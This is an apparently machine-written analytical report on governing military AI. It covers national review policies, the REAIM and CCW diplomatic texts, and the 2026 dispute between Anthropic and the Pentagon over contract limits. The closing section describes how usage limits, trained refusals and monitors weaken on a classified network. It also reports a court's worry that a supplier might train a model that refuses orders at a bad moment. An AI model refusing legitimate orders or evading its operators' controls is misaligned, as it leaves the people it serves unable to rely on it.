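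States also have to decide which software to review. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that legal review concerns effects, so target-recognition software is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or a data centre. This argument is persuasive for a tool that proposes targets, since its errors can lead directly to an unlawful attack. It is less obviously right for a program that only combines maps, though an out-of-date map can also lead to an unlawful attack.

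### Australia's policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) makes legal review part of development. Staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they put AI into a weapon, and lawyers help decide at which stages an Article 36 review is necessary. Early advice is useful because engineers can still change the design. The policy does not specify how much retraining would require another review.

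Every system must have an Accountable Officer, who answers for it at its current stage. For the munition, this might be a procurement manager at first and an army commander later. The manager must document the handover and explain the weapon's limits, and remains accountable for decisions made before the handover. Naming one officer makes responsibility clearer than spreading it across a committee, but that officer could have to answer for a model that nobody fully understands.

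The same officer chooses a "control model", the way people direct the system. A person might approve each action or supervise from a distance, and the policy also allows machines to work in teams with other machines. The policy therefore does not require a human to approve every attack. Australia's partners have no common wording on human judgment and control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists separate American, British and NATO versions.

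The policy is much less specific about testing. It calls for "robust Test and Evaluation" but gives no procedure, sample size or maximum error rate. It also has no risk scale like Britain's and no rule for referring the riskiest systems to ministers. One officer could approve the munition after 300 trials while another demanded 30,000, and both could claim to have followed the policy.

The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* praises Australia's defence AI policy for matching controls to risk and covering the newest general-purpose models, but questions how its traceability and accountability duties will work in practice, mainly for electronic warfare. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* recommends that Australia publicly refrain from automating certain decisions.

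The policy's wording is vague, so an ally could not rely on an Australian approval without asking to see the tests behind it. Australia may still test well, since the policy is an 11-page statement of general rules and detailed test procedures may exist elsewhere.

### Japan, India, France and South Korea

In June 2025, Japan's defence procurement agency issued one of the more practical public texts, a set of guidelines for research and development on equipment that uses AI. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk, depending on how the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, so a project without adequate human involvement in attacks should fail the legal and policy review. The guidelines cover only research and development, so changes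 made once the equipment is in use fall under other rules.

India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, and it gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging whether a system meets them. ETAI emphasizes the quality of the system, while JSP 936 devotes more attention to who must approve it. The two could complement each other, since the British officer who approves a system needs evidence to do so, and Indian evaluators need someone to act on a bad result.

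France distinguishes between fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it rejects, and "partially autonomous" ones, which it may use. Its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, explained the distinction in 2021. Commanders may let a partially autonomous weapon identify and attack targets within limits they set on time, place and mission, but the weapon must not change those limits on its own. French policy sounds stricter than the American directive but may permit many of the same weapons.

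South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used solely for defence or national security, much as the European Union's AI Act does. South Korea hosted the 2024 REAIM summit but does not appear to have published a detailed military counterpart to JSP 936.

### Israel, China and Russia

Israel's armed forces published a short statement in June 2024, during the war in Gaza, about the data tools they use in intelligence work. According to the statement, these tools help analysts but do not replace them, and an analyst must examine each proposed target independently. The protection this gives depends on how long the examination takes and how often analysts reject a proposal. Outsiders need those figures to judge whether the examination is careful or a formality.

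China's public diplomatic papers on military AI do not give its engineers practical instructions, such as how many test trials to run. In a December 2021 position paper, the Chinese government urged states to keep relevant weapons under human control and make military AI safer and more reliable. It later defined "unacceptable" autonomous weapons narrowly, as those that have five features at once, including that nobody can stop them and that they evolve through learning.

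China's working rules are in national military standards, which carry the prefix GJB, and in regulations from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Many of these texts are not public. When the commission issued a new regulation on equipment testing in 2022, state media summarised it without printing the full text.

Titles and older editions of standards, purchase notices and articles by military researchers can still show outsiders what the armed forces want to buy and which technical problems concern them, but not how often commanders waive a test or how many systems fail. Chinese and American methods share some common ground because China's 1990 system safety standard, GJB 900, drew on an earlier edition of the American MIL-STD-882. However, similar methods do not guarantee similar risk thresholds or that units follow the standard.

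China and the United States have both affirmed that humans will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, though The Strategist adds the qualifier "at least on paper".

Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI in 2022, and Russian diplomats outlined it at the UN in 2023. Russia accepts that people should control such weapons and remain responsible for them, but insists that each state should choose the form of control. This is a general position rather than a procedure, so an outsider could not use it to determine whether a Russian weapon had been adequately tested.

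### Where the rules differ

The table compares the main public texts. A dash means that no clear public rule appears to exist.

| State | What counts as autonomous | Human role | Risk classification | Testing duty | Legal review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Selects and attacks targets without further human action | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Matrix of severity and probability | Realistic tests before fielding | Required by its own policy | Most general rules |
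| United Kingdom | Pursues broad goals and chooses its own course of action | Meaningful human control, suited to the context | Five ethical risk ratings | Separate verification, and retesting after updates | Article 36 | Directive, but not the detailed guidance |
| Australia | – | Accountable Officer chooses the control model | Controls in proportion to risk, without set levels | "Robust" tests, without a procedure | Article 36 | General policy |
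| France | Separates fully from partially autonomous weapons | Commanders set the limits | – | – | Article 36 | Ethics opinions |
| Japan | Excludes fully autonomous lethal weapons from development | Adequate human involvement | High or low | Technical review of high-risk projects | Article 36 | Development guidelines |
| India | – | – | – | Evaluation criteria under five principles | Not bound by Article 36 | Outline of ETAI |
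| South Korea | – | – | – | – | Article 36 | Civilian law with a defence exemption |
| Israel | – | Analysts examine proposed targets | – | – | Not bound by Article 36 | Short statement |
| China | "Unacceptable" weapons must have five features at once | Human control, in diplomatic papers | – | 2022 regulation, known from summaries | Article 36 | Diplomatic papers, few military rules |
| Russia | Uncrewed systems without an operator, excluding munitions | Human control in a form the state chooses | – | – | Article 36 | Outline of a concept |

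Differing definitions are the most immediate obstacle to adopting another state's rules. The munition that searches for armoured vehicles is autonomous under the American directive. Britain might class it as merely "automated" if it follows a fixed search pattern and attacks whatever matches its programmed targets. France could call it partially autonomous and allow it, while Japan would probably refuse to develop it. Under the Chinese definition, it would not be "unacceptable" if its software stayed fixed, and Russia's definition excludes munitions. A government that copied another's approval procedure without also copying the definitions could end up reviewing different weapons.

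The United States and Britain also differ on which systems need senior approval. If the United States adopted Britain's system, an autonomous weapon with a low risk rating could avoid the review that American policy now requires. British targeting software could no longer be sent to senior officials because of its rating if Britain adopted the American system. Either country could review both autonomous weapons and any other system with a high rating, but this would add work for officials who already have too little specialist help.

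Legal duties are harder to copy because they depend on treaties. The United States, India and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not require them to review new weapons. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy and could share methods with Britain or Australia. But an American government could change that policy by itself, while the treaty would still bind those allies.

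Countries can share general principles more easily than procedures. Liivoja finds the American, British and NATO lists of principles relatively easy to compare because their purpose and scope are similar. Unlike the British list, the American and NATO lists include a separate principle that people must be able to govern the system, but Britain's JSP 936 contains many of the same requirements in its rules on human control and on halting dangerous systems.

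Even when it agrees with an ally on principles, Britain does not automatically accept that ally's approval of an AI system. Under JSP 936, a British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the armed forces use it. The rule is weaker for British AI going to a partner, where the officer "should" check, as far as possible, that its use would be consistent with that policy. An ally that wanted to sell Britain the munition would therefore have to supply evidence in a form that British assessors could use. Australia's policy, for example, does not guarantee that such evidence exists.

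## How governments draft shared norms of use

Governments draft shared norms for military AI in two main ways. Sometimes a few states write a text and invite others to endorse it, which is quick but lets states that dislike the text stay out. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), every party must accept the whole text. This keeps Russia and the United States in the same talks, but it also lets either one block the text.

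### Texts that states can choose to endorse

Governments have endorsed four main texts of the first kind, none of them legally binding.

| Text | Drafted by | Main requests | Endorsements | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States, which revised it after consulting others | Legal reviews, senior oversight, training, testing, a way to switch systems off | About 60 | China, Russia, India |
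| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | The Netherlands, with South Korea | National strategies, research, exchange of lessons | About 60, including China and the United States | Russia, India, Israel |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | South Korea, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore | National rules, human involvement, further talks on testing and oversight | About 60, including the United States | China, Russia, India |
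| REAIM text from A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain, with earlier hosts | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing | 35 of the 85 countries attending | China, Russia, United States |

The US State Department presented the first version of the Political Declaration in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised one that November. The revision dropped a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The revised version's ten measures closely follow Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's ethical principles. The United States could therefore endorse it without changing its own policy, while smaller allies received a ready-made list of measures to adopt.

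The first REAIM summit took place in the same city in the same week. Its Call to Action is the only one of the four texts that both China and the United States endorsed, probably because it required so little. A government could satisfy most of it by writing a strategy and joining further discussions. The organisers had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Russia has in any case insisted that such talks belong in the CCW, where it has a veto.

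*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that critics of both 2023 texts complained mainly that they never defined "responsible AI". The 20-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more specific, and names decision-support systems for combat as one of the uses that deserve particular attention. But the states that endorsed it committed only to "further discussions" on such things as testing protocols and national oversight. They also agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper military research.

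China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and it gave little explanation. One possible reason is the nuclear commitment, which the United States had dropped from its declaration and which the Blueprint restored in almost the same words. China cannot have objected to the basic idea, because two months later President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Blueprint also covers every action critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which could extend to software that analyses warnings of an incoming attack.

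At the A Coruña summit, the United States did not sign the joint text either. A month earlier, the Pentagon's new AI strategy had made speed its priority. Some delegates said that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made other governments reluctant to sign joint texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that an enemy will ignore them.

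### Majority votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions that Russia or the United States opposes, because no state has a veto there, but its resolutions do not bind states. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against and China abstaining. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3. The United States voted for both, then voted against the next one in late 2025.

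The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject of their summits, military AI in general, to the UN General Assembly, which passed their resolution by 159 votes to 2 in December 2024. A follow-up resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Governments could discuss all of military AI there, including decision-support systems, but had no mandate to negotiate rules.

The wider scope matters because a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of military AI. It would not have applied to the Barisha strike, for example, because a commander called in the attack. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI in general. Merging the talks could make agreement even harder, but the same rules on testing and training would make sense for both.

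### How the CCW expert group works

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties, who have added five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, or GGE on LAWS. The group decides by consensus, so in practice any party can block a decision.

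In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The deliberately neutral word "instrument" could mean a treaty or a declaration, so states that disagreed about the form of the result could start work on its contents.

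The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegates objected to wording or proposed their own. Agreement on any paragraph was only provisional. A state that had accepted 20 paragraphs could still reject the whole text because of the next one, so it had a great deal of bargaining power in the last few disputes.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) describes a dispute over the word "identify".

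If a weapon must do all three things to count, a manufacturer could argue that a drone falls outside the definition because a separate computer identifies its targets. The draft partly closes this loophole by treating a weapon and its connected components as one system.

Before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, in den Bosch put on record how delegates had agreed to read the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended, and a weapon also counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the individual ones. The munition from the earlier sections, which attacks any armoured vehicle in a 10-kilometre square, would therefore count. An army could not avoid the definition by calling every vehicle in the square a "target group", a term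 that leaves more room for argument under Directive 3000.09.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The rolling text has two tiers. The first prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons through human control, legal reviews, realistic tests, training and incident investigations.

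The munition could be lawful in open desert but prohibited over snow-covered villages, where it is far less accurate. The draft sets no error rate at which a weapon moves from one tier to the other, so each state would still decide that for itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of war, supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first, set out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

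The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would let the munition seek out armoured vehicles but would stop an army from adding buses to its target list. It would not protect a clinic beside a radar, so commanders would still have to judge proportionality.

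These additions would take the first tier beyond existing law, which is why they are hard to get past a veto. They would also be easier to apply than the general prohibitions, because an inspector could check whether a target profile includes people, while experts could argue for years about whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate.

### What the group removed to reach agreement

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, as in den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations. Delegates had in fact stopped the clock and finished early the next morning. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's definition and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. It also listed what states, including Russia and the United States, had weakened:

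- The report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons.
- It covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier wording covered all international law, including human rights law.
- It leaves out ethical considerations.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The last cut matters most for engineers, because the July draft had required these four qualities and testers can measure at least some of them. A reliability requirement would have raised the questions in the section on testing, such as how many trials are enough and in what conditions. Without that requirement, the shared text is a weaker basis for a technical standard.

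Some governments accepted the remaining text only as they interpreted it. Türkiye stated that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It added that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. The chair promised to record the statement. Türkiye and Austria, which wants a treaty, could therefore both join the consensus, although they disagreed about whether it changed anything.

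### The November 2026 review conference

The parties then had to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, up from 42 a year earlier. Seventy of the 76 were CCW parties, just over half of all CCW parties. In November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, but it included those that were only open to negotiating.

Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes the conference in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but its supporters then gave up one part of the proposal after another.

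| Time | Proposed wording | What supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Agreement that there would be negotiations |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" | A clear commitment to new rules |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The promise of a protocol |
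| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol, and any of them can block that decision too.

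Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The claim has some merit, since the mandate is now for an instrument rather than elements of one. But the group already had a nearly complete set of elements, and states have postponed their most important dispute. Løvold's conclusion that supporters of a treaty should now look elsewhere is reasonable, at least if they want binding rules within a few years.

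### Who wants what

**Russia** argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence interests. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Without them, the delegation could not agree to negotiate even if other delegates persuaded it.

The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. It has also resisted the word "control", and in March its delegation suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

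China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. It can therefore side with supporters of a ban without giving up much. Neither JURIST nor Løvold names China among the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November, and China had no need to block it because Russia and the United States objected.

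The states seeking a treaty include Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which led the effort in November. They argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The ICRC agrees that new rules are needed and said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. Either route would probably produce stricter rules, but Russia and the United States would probably not join, so the rules would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

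### One clause in four texts

A few words can make a large difference in the clause on the human role in using force. The table applies each version of the clause to the munition, which has no radio link after a commander launches it.

| Text | Key wording | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Launch without seeing each target, if senior reviewers find that appropriate |
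| Political Declaration, February 2023 | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, with each state reviewing itself |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | "Appropriate care" | Launch after careful development and training, with no separate requirement for judgment |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement" | Launch if people were involved at some stage |
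| CCW rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Launch within limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks |

The Political Declaration applies to all military AI, so it covers far more systems than the directive, but it sets a lower standard for each one. Exercising judgment requires someone to assess a situation, whereas an engineer can exercise care months before a war begins. Removing "human judgment" from this clause made it easier for a state to endorse the declaration without deciding what a commander must know before an attack.

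The Blueprint restores the reference to human judgment and adds human control, but it refers only to "measures that relate to" them. A training course relates to human control even if the trained operator later has no way to stop the weapon. The United States endorsed this wording in 2024, two years before its delegation objected to the term "human control" in the CCW. The looser phrasing probably made the Blueprint easier to endorse, although the change of administration may explain more of the difference between the two positions.

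The CCW draft is the most useful of the four texts because it lists measures. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. It should also be possible to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it should have a way to destroy or deactivate itself. Without a radio link, nobody can call the munition off, but the "and/or" means that a timer that disables it after an hour would be enough. An inspector could test that timer, but could not test whether someone had taken "appropriate care".

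Even so, the draft's main verb is "should", and it sets no maximum area or time. One army could limit the munition to an hour and another to a week, and both could claim to have followed the draft. The draft also presents human control as a means of complying with the law, so a state could argue that a sufficiently accurate weapon needs very little of it.

The word "appropriate" appears eight times in the Blueprint, four of them in the phrase "as appropriate". Sometimes it allows for differences between situations, such as how much time a crew has to examine a target. Elsewhere it lets a government decide whether to do something at all. For example, the Blueprint stresses the importance of national strategies, policies and "legislation as appropriate", so a state that never intends to pass a law can still endorse the Blueprint.

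Governments sign texts with such phrases because each can interpret them in its own way. If a draft required a person to approve every target, the United States would have to give up weapons that its directive allows. If it stated that a commander's decision to launch is always enough, Austria and the ICRC would probably reject it. All of them can accept a sentence that says "appropriate" instead. Türkiye was unusually open about this in September, when it said the qualifiers in the report's recommendations were essential for it to join the consensus.

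### Two assessments of the existing norms

In CIGI Paper No. 300, Tim Sweijs and Sofia Romansky compare 13 international texts on AI, about half of them military. They sort the texts' contents into seven areas and consider whether key states would adopt each norm and whether anyone could verify or enforce compliance.

| Area | Adoption | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law | High | Low | Low |
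| Responsibility and accountability | Relatively high | Difficult | Difficult |
| Explainability and traceability | Medium | Feasible | Complicated |
| Reducing bias and harm | Comparatively high | Promising, once more precise | Somewhat less promising |
| Reliability | Comparatively high | No clear rating | No clear rating |
| Ability to intervene and switch off | Relatively low | Comparatively higher | Low |
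| Exchange of practices | Underdeveloped | No clear rating | No clear rating |

The norms that are easiest to adopt tend to be hard to verify. Every government can promise to obey international law, partly because the texts rarely specify which rules they mean or how those rules apply to AI. A requirement that systems have a working off switch is harder to agree on, though compliance is easier to check. Sweijs and Romansky recommend that future talks move from concepts to technical and operational detail.

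The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. It gauged how much attention a text gave to a norm by the norm's share of the words and the amount of detail, a method it calls "admittedly rough". Word share is an imperfect guide because a long paragraph can have little substance. The paper also predates the A Coruña text and most of the CCW draft, which went into more operational detail than the texts it examined.

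The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up after the first REAIM summit, reached a compatible conclusion in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. It argued that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and maintain them throughout its life. It also called for humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two assessments are not fully independent, because Sweijs is scientific adviser to the commission's secretariat.

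The commission's approach would help turn norms into something engineers can test. If a government decided early that the munition must deactivate itself after an hour, its engineers could design the timer and its testers could try to make it fail. A year later, the CCW group removed design and development from its report, although the commission thought shared norms would do the most good at that stage.

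### Do vague texts change behaviour?

The best-documented case is discouraging. The United States wrote a declaration that asks states to test military AI rigorously, then cut most of the civilian posts in its operational testing office. Other endorsing states had no procedure for challenging the cuts, and they could not easily have shown that the cuts broke the declaration, because it does not specify how much testing is enough.

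The evidence that the declarations influence governments is weaker. Britain, Japan and Australia have all published more exact policies since 2023, and the declarations may have encouraged them. But Britain had already adopted principles for military AI in 2022, before any of the four texts existed. It would be much better evidence if a government with no policy endorsed a declaration and then changed a weapon because of it.

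States can also endorse norms mainly for their reputation, which CIGI's paper calls "norm signalling". According to the same paper, a successful norm spreads when a few states promote an idea, a critical number accept it, and the rest face growing disadvantages if they stay out. Endorsements of the REAIM texts instead fell from about 60 in 2024 to 35 in 2026. Support for a CCW treaty has grown, but not among the states whose agreement matters most.

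Yet diplomats clearly think that wording matters. Russia held up a conference until 3:30 in the morning over the word "negotiate", presumably because it expected the word to have some effect. Later texts can also reuse earlier wording. The nuclear commitment in the first American declaration, for example, reappeared in the Blueprint. A vague text can therefore supply language for a stronger one, even if it restrains nobody in the meantime.

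Legally binding rules do not guarantee restraint either. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. But they had to give six months' public notice, so other countries knew that their policy had changed. A state that has promised only "appropriate" human involvement can reduce that involvement immediately, without withdrawing from the commitment or telling anyone.

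## Limits on use written into suppliers' contracts

A company that sells AI to an army can also use the contract to limit what the army does with it. Unlike a diplomatic declaration, a contract binds the buyer, and a company can write one without waiting for countries to agree. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over two such limits. The court records from that dispute show that a supplier can enforce little once its model runs on a classified network.

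### What a supplier can enforce

Most AI companies have a usage policy that lists what customers must not do with the company's models. The policy binds an army once a contract includes it, whether the army buys directly or through a contractor such as Palantir. The company can also train the model to refuse some requests, add filters that block others, and suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Most of these measures weaken when the model runs on a network that the company cannot access.

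| Limit | On the company's own cloud | On a closed classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The company can look for breaches, then sue or end the contract | Still binding, but the company may never learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work, unless the buyer obtains a version that refuses less |
| Filters and monitoring | Can block a request or alert the company | Work only as far as the buyer allows |
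| Suspension | Takes effect at once | The company can only withhold support and new versions |

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for its model Claude at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A monitor gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company also could not read the military's requests, alter the installed model or shut it down. The order therefore describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

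Trained refusals stay with the model wherever it is used, but they are crude. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A model can also fail to refuse a prohibited use, because it receives the request but not the purpose behind it. A request to find trucks in aerial photographs might come from a relief agency or a drone unit.

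A contract clause can still influence an army that no outsider monitors. Military lawyers read contracts, and an official who orders a prohibited use exposes the department to a legal claim if the use becomes known. But without outside monitoring, the limit depends mostly on the buyer's good faith.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

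During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Such a clause is unusual in defence contracts, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

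The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then made the demand a general rule. It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a security risk and essential.

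Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

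Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained about the company's hostility in the press and about an executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

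### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws.

| Measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban | Military contractors cut all business with Anthropic | California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August |
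| Designation under section 3252, a 2010 procurement law | Excludes Anthropic from national security systems | California court set it aside on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to installed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

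The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. It reasoned that Anthropic cannot change an installed model but shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use models that are never updated, or "trapped in amber". It also held that the Pentagon acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deception and arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

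The majority had a reasonable concern about new versions, but any AI supplier could pose the same risk. A company with firm views on the use of force might train a later model to refuse certain orders, and the model could refuse at a bad moment even if nobody intended harm. The Pentagon tests each version before use, but tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in stating its restrictions openly, which a company planning sabotage would have little reason to do.

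Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). A victory might come too late to matter much in practice. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by 10 September.

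### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's announcement, as Lawfare recounts. Google followed in April with an agreement for classified work, whose terms are known only from press reports. The table compares both agreements with the terms Anthropic wanted.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's reported terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
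| General rule | All uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | No intentional domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance not intended without appropriate human oversight |
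| Technical control | None after installation | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety systems and cleared staff | Google helps to adjust safety settings on request |

OpenAI's clause on weapons may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* criticizes the whole agreement on the same grounds, arguing that existing law has wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. OpenAI's head of national security has said the company intended "lawful" to mean lawful when the contract was signed. If the contract does not state this clearly, the Pentagon could read it differently.

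The surveillance clause depends on the word "intentional", which a former Pentagon official called a "get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). For example, an agency could collect messages from millions of foreigners and describe any Americans' messages it also collected as incidental. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract kept OpenAI's tools from the Pentagon's spy agencies. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

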